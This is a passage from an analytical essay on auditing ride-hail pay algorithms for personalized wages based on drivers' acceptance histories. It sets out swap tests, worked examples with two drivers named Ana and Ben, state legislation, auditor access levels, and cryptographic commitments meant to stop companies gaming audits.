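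The auditor also has to limit the candidate goals. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that a goal giving every outcome the same score makes any behavior optimal, so it fits any data without explaining it. The auditor therefore needs a short list of plausible goals, a good estimate of how drivers respond to pay, the platform's legal and budget limits, and changes in fares or supply that weren't caused by something drivers care about, ideally from random price experiments. Castillo's test of Uber's goals in Houston and Fisher's estimate from Uber's commission both inferred goals from the company's behavior, and both had to assume a good deal about the market.

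Auditing is easier when the company has stated its goal. If Uber said it values a completed trip at $3, the formula would predict offers of $14 on a $20 fare and $15 on a $22 fare. Offers of $12.50 and $13.50 would show that either the statement or the auditor's assumptions about costs and drivers were wrong. A useful specification would therefore name the quantity the software maximizes, its constraints (such as a budget or a maximum take rate) and the data it may use. The limits on data are the easiest to check, because the auditor does not have to know the goal.

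### The history-swap test

"Pay is not personalized" can be written as a rule about the pay software. Let x be the job, including the distance from the driver to the pickup. Let m be the state of the market, including how many drivers have already refused this job. Let h be the driver's acceptance history. The rule is that for every job, every market state and any two histories h and h′,

w(x, m, h) = w(x, m, h′).

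Uber says it does not consider acceptance rates or prior trips when it calculates fares. If that is true, changing only the acceptance rate or the record of prior trips entered into its software should never change the fare.

Someone with access to the software could test the rule in an afternoon, without drivers at a table or customers waiting:

1. Draw a random sample from the offer log and run each offer through the software again with nothing changed. The result should match the logged pay to the cent. If it doesn't, the auditor has the wrong version of the software or is missing an input.
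2. Replace the driver's history with another driver's. Recalculate everything the software derives from it, such as a predicted chance of acceptance, and leave the job and the market alone.
3. Record the new offer minus the old one for every swap.
4. Repeat all of this whenever the company updates the model.

If software sets pay partly at random, the auditor also has to keep the random numbers and the experimental group the same in both runs. Otherwise, a pricing experiment will look like personalization.

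A good report gives the share of offers that changed, the largest change, and the average change when a history full of acceptances replaces one full of refusals. The average difference across all swaps is the wrong measure because increases and decreases can cancel out. For example, if Ben's $10 offer becomes $11 with Ana's history, and Ana's $15 offer becomes $14 with Ben's, the average difference is zero, even though Ben's history lowers the offer by $1 on both trips.

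If none of 3,000 random swaps changes the offer, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one swap in 1,000 would. In general, this upper limit is three divided by the number of swaps. Software that cut pay only for the few drivers who almost never refuse could still pass the test, so the sample should include many extreme histories as well as random ones.

### Passing the test while using reservation wages

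A company could replace acceptance history in its software with something that predicts it. Drivers who cash out their earnings every evening, for instance, might accept lower offers than drivers who wait for the weekly payment. Software that used this pattern would pass the test, because swapping acceptance histories doesn't change the cash-out record. The data could also come from outside the app. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo about payroll and scheduling software, warns that data brokers and verification services can feed scores about workers back into the systems that affect their pay.

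The remedy is to swap the driver's whole record except for a short list of permitted facts, such as position and class of car. Some information about individual drivers will still leak through. In a small town with three drivers on a weeknight, for example, the "local acceptance rate" is classed as part of the market state but mostly reflects those three drivers' choices.

Dispatch is the bigger gap. Suppose passengers pay $24 for an airport trip and $16 for a local one, and the app pays any driver $14 for the airport trip and $8 for the local one. Each trip takes a driver half an hour, including the wait, and two requests of each kind arrive every hour. Ana refuses trips that pay less than $10, and Ben accepts any trip.

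If the platform shared the trips evenly, Ana would refuse her local trip, so it would have to raise local pay to $10. Each driver would then earn $24 an hour, and the platform would keep $32. But the platform knows from Ben's history that he accepts $8. It sends both airport trips to Ana and both local trips to Ben:

| | Ana earns per hour | Ben earns per hour | Platform keeps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
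| Trips shared evenly, local pay raised to $10 | $24 | $24 | $32 |
| Ben always gets the local trips, at $8 | $28 | $16 | $36 |

Ben loses $8 an hour, which Ana and the platform split. The history-swap test doesn't detect this because the local trip would also pay Ana $8, even though she never sees it.

A rising offer can have the same effect. Suppose every job starts at $8 and goes up by $1 after each refusal, under the same formula for everyone. If the app approaches drivers in order of their estimated reservation wages, lowest first, Ben always sees the first and lowest offer, and a choosier driver sees the job only after the price has gone up. Kala guesses that Uber approaches drivers in roughly this order, because that would explain why drivers who refuse few offers might wait less between trips. The evidence for shorter waits is thin. By one of Kala's two measures of waiting, upfront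 pay shortened waits slightly more for these drivers, and by the other slightly less. Neither difference is statistically significant.

A test that covers offers alone will also miss bonuses that only some drivers get, like Ana's $100 in the earlier example.

### A second test, on hourly earnings

To catch these methods, the test has to cover what a history is worth over an hour or a week. With the market held constant, a driver's expected earnings per logged-in hour are

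H(h) = Σ r(x, h) × a(x) × w(x) + b(h).

The sum runs over the kinds of job x. The rate r(x, h) is how many offers of that kind the app sends per hour to a driver with history h, a(x) is the share of them the driver accepts, w(x) is the pay, and b(h) is bonuses per hour. If the software has passed the history-swap test, w(x) is the same for everybody, and the difference between two histories comes to

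H(h) − H(h′) = Σ [r(x, h) − r(x, h′)] × a(x) × w(x) + b(h) − b(h′).

The second rule is that this difference should be zero. In the example, a driver who accepts everything would earn $28 an hour with Ana's history and $16 with Ben's, so the software breaks this rule by $12 an hour even though it pays the same for every trip.

The formula uses the same acceptance pattern, a(x), for both histories because Ana's own refusals also affect what she earns, and a platform shouldn't be held responsible for those. It compares what would happen to the same driver, making the same choices from now on, if her past were different. The formula also counts logged-in hours, since otherwise a platform could make a driver wait longer because of her history without affecting the result.

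An auditor can answer only part of this question by replaying the log. They can swap Ana's and Ben's histories in the dispatch software and see whether the next airport trip goes to Ben. But that trip would change where Ben is when later trips are assigned, and the log doesn't show which trips he would have been offered from there. Measuring the swap's effect on a week's earnings requires either a simulation of the whole market or a live experiment.

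For a month, the platform would replace the histories of randomly chosen drivers with an average history in the data it gives its dispatch and bonus software. The analysis should look separately at drivers who rarely refuse, because a gain for Ben and a loss for Ana could cancel out. If hourly earnings have a standard deviation of $6 between drivers, the sample-size formula used for paired tests gives about 565 drivers in each group to detect a $1 difference. That would be a small experiment for Uber, but an outside group would struggle to recruit that many drivers.

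Some drivers want airport trips and others want to stay near home. A strict version of this rule would make dispatch ignore these preferences and send both groups trips they'd refuse. One compromise is to let dispatch use preferences that drivers enter in the app, but not ones the software infers from the trips they accepted. A driver who takes $8 trips because rent is due would then not get more of them by default.

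### Banning inputs or regulating results

Legislators can apply the same logic by banning the use of certain data in pay decisions. American states have tried this since 2025, but none seems to have succeeded yet. The CHRO Association's *States Throw Spotlight on Use of AI for Compensation Decisions* lists bills on AI and pay from California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois in 2025, and from New York and Maryland for 2026.

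Colorado's came closest. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have prohibited "individualized wage setting", meaning the use of software that analyzes surveillance data as more than an incidental factor in setting a worker's pay. It addressed most of the evasions above by covering independent contractors as well as employees, and inferences about groups as well as individuals. It also counted bonuses, and task assignments that directly affect earnings, as wages, so always sending Ben the local trips could have broken the law.

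Under the narrow exemption for pay, a company could set individual pay if it used only data directly related to seniority or to the tasks it hired the worker for, including performance, and told workers in plain language which data it used and how. A platform might well have argued that accepting offers is part of a driver's performance. If a court had agreed, the company could have kept using acceptance histories as long as it told workers.

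The state senate passed the bill 19 to 15, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*, 2026). Polis wrote that it would catch any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage, and that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices" (Route Fifty, *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also called the bill overbroad in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026). The privacy group EPIC, which testified for it, replies in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had a long list of exemptions for discounts.

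EPIC is right about customers, but the bill had no matching list for workers, so it could have banned a bonus that raised one driver's pay while allowing a student discount. It also explicitly allowed customer prices to vary with supply and demand, but had no such clause for pay. Its sponsors could fix both problems in a new version. One of them, Javier Mabrey, has promised to bring the bill back next session (Common Dreams, 2026).

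California appears to have dropped a rule on pay from its workplace software bill before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad measure, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* (Cardman, 2025). In June 2026, its successor, SB 947, still had a clause on pay, which a California Legislature analysis describes as barring employers from using individualized worker data to inform pay unless they could justify the differences. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill as passed, covers automated discipline and dismissal but lists no rule on pay. Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027.

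Two New York State Senate bills on pay have apparently not moved since early 2026. One defines algorithmic wage-setting in terms of data about "an employee", which would leave out drivers whom the law treats as contractors. The other, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would prohibit "surveillance wages".

Lawmakers have had more success regulating customer prices. In April 2026, Maryland banned grocery stores from using personal data to set prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry-Wide Surveillance Pricing Ban to Advance in NY Senate*. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) describes a much wider ban that New York's legislature passed in June. Neither ban covers what a platform pays its drivers.

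Alternatively, a law can regulate results instead of the software, by setting minimum pay for each hour or capping the take rate. The table shows how several rules would affect Ana and Ben, assuming that fares stay the same and that the platform keeps sending Ben the local trips unless the rule forbids it.

| Rule | Ana earns per hour | Ben earns per hour | Platform keeps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
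| No rule | $28 | $16 | $36 |
| At least $20 per logged-in hour | $28 | $20 | $32 |
| Take rate of at most 40% across all trips | Up to $32 | As little as $16 | $32 |
| Take rate of at most 40% on every trip | $28.80 | $19.20 | $32 |
| No acceptance histories in pay or dispatch | $24 | $24 | $32 |

Every rule in this example costs the platform $4 an hour, but Ben's gain ranges from nothing to more than $4. The overall cap helps him least because the platform can meet it by paying Ana more. Among the rules on results, the hourly minimum helps him most, though it would have no effect if he earned $21 and Ana earned $33.

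Rules on results are much easier to enforce than a ban on using acceptance histories. An inspector needs hours, fares and payments, which the company already records, even if the model changes often. Checking whether a platform used acceptance histories requires access to its software. A ban on histories also does nothing about pay that is low for everybody, such as the common offer of $12.50 in the first example. But minimums and caps can change fares and the number of trips, as Fisher's simulations and the results of delivery minimums suggest, so their effects on earnings are harder to predict than the table implies.

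### The case for and against a ban

Kala objects that blanket bans on personalized pay may make the market less efficient, since personalized pay can allow trips to be completed that would be lost if every worker got the same offer. Kala suggests keeping personalized pay and sharing the proceeds, for example by taxing platform profits and distributing the money to workers as a lump sum, or by making it easier for rivals to enter the market.

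In the first example, full personalization costs drivers their whole surplus of $2.81 per request. A tax of that amount, paid out to drivers, would restore what they had lost as a group and still leave the platform with $7.19, more than it earns from the best common offer. But the government would have to know how much of the profit came from personalization, and a flat payment would not go mainly to the drivers who lost the most. With a legal minimum of $15, every trip would also be completed, without personalization or a tax. Setting the minimum correctly requires knowing fares and reservation wages, though, and at a minimum of $21 the $20 trip would not happen.

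Dubal supports a ban for different reasons. In *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, she argues that pay which varies from person to person and hour to hour breaks with the American expectation of equal pay for equal work, and that drivers experience it as gambling. The ban she proposes, which workers could not sign away, would also give companies less reason to collect and keep data on workers. She thinks making drivers employees would not be enough, because minimum wages are low, the law often leaves out waiting time, and an employer could still personalize pay above the minimum.

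Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, has also proposed banning this kind of pay. Kala describes her concern as economic and racial inequality. According to Dubal, Teachout suggests limiting the ban to companies with a controlling share of the market. This limit makes economic sense, since a platform whose drivers can easily leave has less to gain from knowing their reservation wages. But the relevant market is local, and a company with a modest national share may be the only platform operating in a particular town.

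Dubal leaves open several questions about how to design a ban, and the answers would determine which of the three candidate objectives it covers. One is whether a company could still use software to change pay if the change applied to everyone. If so, a platform could keep widening its margin based on workers' average behavior. Another is whether to ban all bonuses or only those that some workers don't get. The efficiency objection is strongest against Dubal's widest option, a ban on all digitally determined pay per ride, because that would also prevent platforms from paying more when drivers are scarce. The objection is weaker against a ban only on using acceptance histories to set pay, since platforms could still raise offers for everyone until the market clears.

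### What each level of access can verify

Auditors can get very different degrees of access, and more access does not always replace less:

| Access | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as screenshots, trip records and pay slips | Whether offers or hourly earnings differ; whether a minimum or cap holds | Why they differ |
| Offer logs | Whether offers track acceptance histories among similar jobs, markets and positions | Whether the history or something related to it is the cause |
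| Model queries | Whether changing only the history changes the offer | Whether drivers face the same model; anything that happens through software the auditor can't query |
| Code and training targets | Which data each model receives and what its training rewards | What the trained model has actually learned |
| Live experiments | What a history does to hourly earnings through pay, dispatch and bonuses together | What the company intended; what the next version will do |

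Code and training targets are the only direct evidence of a written objective. Chen and colleagues' paper on Uber's incentive budget never specifies what its quantity *obj* measures, but the code must define it. If an auditor found a pay model that took each driver's history as input and was rewarded for the fare minus the driver's pay, that would be strong evidence that the model was built to use those histories to increase the platform's margin. A reward for completed trips would be less conclusive, because a model with a fixed pay budget, as in the earlier example, could still learn to offer less to drivers who accept anyway, and only queries or experiments would reveal it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems that access to its internals and documentation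 would expose.

Records of people's decisions also matter. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that regulators cannot rely on the paycheck and need the "decision trail" behind it: the data sources, the rules or thresholds applied, what changed, and who made or approved the change. For a pay algorithm, that would include the document approving a new training target and the results of the experiment that persuaded the approver.

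Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that states are turning from mandatory bias audits to notices for workers, so American law is not moving toward this kind of access. Ben could learn from a notice that software sets his pay, but not whether the software would have offered Ana more.

### Audits that a company can game

A company that knows when it is being audited can change its behavior during the audit. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules, and had shown them a version of the app with cars that did not exist. A company could detect a pay audit too, because thousands of queries about the same trip with different driver histories look nothing like ordinary traffic. It could then answer those queries with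 a model that would pass the audit, while using a different model to set drivers' offers.

Choosing queries more cleverly does not solve the problem for very flexible models, such as modern pricing models. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues study platforms that may change their model after an audit as long as it still gives the answers the auditor saw. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries measures a gap between groups better than picking them at random.

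Drivers' own records give the auditor evidence the company does not control. Suppose a company alters 1% of the offers in its log before handing it over, and drivers have screenshots of 500 offers from the same period. If drivers are no less likely to have screenshots of the altered offers than of the others, the chance that at least one screenshot contradicts the log is at least 99.3%. Drivers therefore have good reason to keep collecting screenshots even after a regulator gets the log.

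Cryptography can tie the company to one model and one log. Each day, the company would publish a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents with a standard formula. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the company later gave an auditor a cleaned-up model, its fingerprint would not match the published one.

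A fingerprint shows that the model has not changed since that day, but not that it produced Ben's $12 offer. A zero-knowledge proof can show that it did. This is a piece of data that lets anyone verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the model with the published fingerprint gives $12 when run on the recorded inputs for this trip. The company could keep the model secret, which answers the usual trade-secret objection. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, in which a company commits to its model and training data and then proves the results of an audit without disclosing either.

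Such proofs take far more computing than the original calculation, so a platform would probably not attach one to every offer, and it wouldn't need to. A regulator could wait until the day was over, then pick 500 offers at random and ask the company for proofs of those. If 1% of the day's offers had come from some other model, the chance that the sample included none of them would be less than 1%.

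The proof verifies the calculation but not whether its inputs are true. A company could keep personal adjustments out of the pay model and hide them in an input called "local demand", giving Ben a lower figure than Ana on the same street. Publishing the fingerprint of a single demand figure for each area and minute would prevent this, because two drivers could then check that their offers used the same figure. Drivers can confirm the distance and pickup point themselves. These checks don't cover dispatch or bonuses unless the company also commits to the dispatch and bonus software.

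### Other software that sets pay or prices

The history-swap test can be used on any system that takes a record about a person and returns an amount of money. Dubal gives the example of an agency app that offers two nurses different pay for the same shift because of what each accepted before. An auditor could keep the shift the same and swap the nurses' records, as with Ana and Ben. The Colorado bill applied one definition of surveillance data to both workers' pay and customers' prices. To test prices, an auditor could use shoppers' purchase histories in place of drivers' acceptances.

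Payroll and scheduling systems are harder to audit. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes several connected programs that record hours, apply rules and thresholds, and pass the results to payroll, so there may be no single model to query. A worker can lose money through an automatic break deduction or a missed bonus threshold even if the hourly rate never changes. The test on total earnings suits these systems better than the test on a single offer, but the auditor would first have to trace which program changed what.
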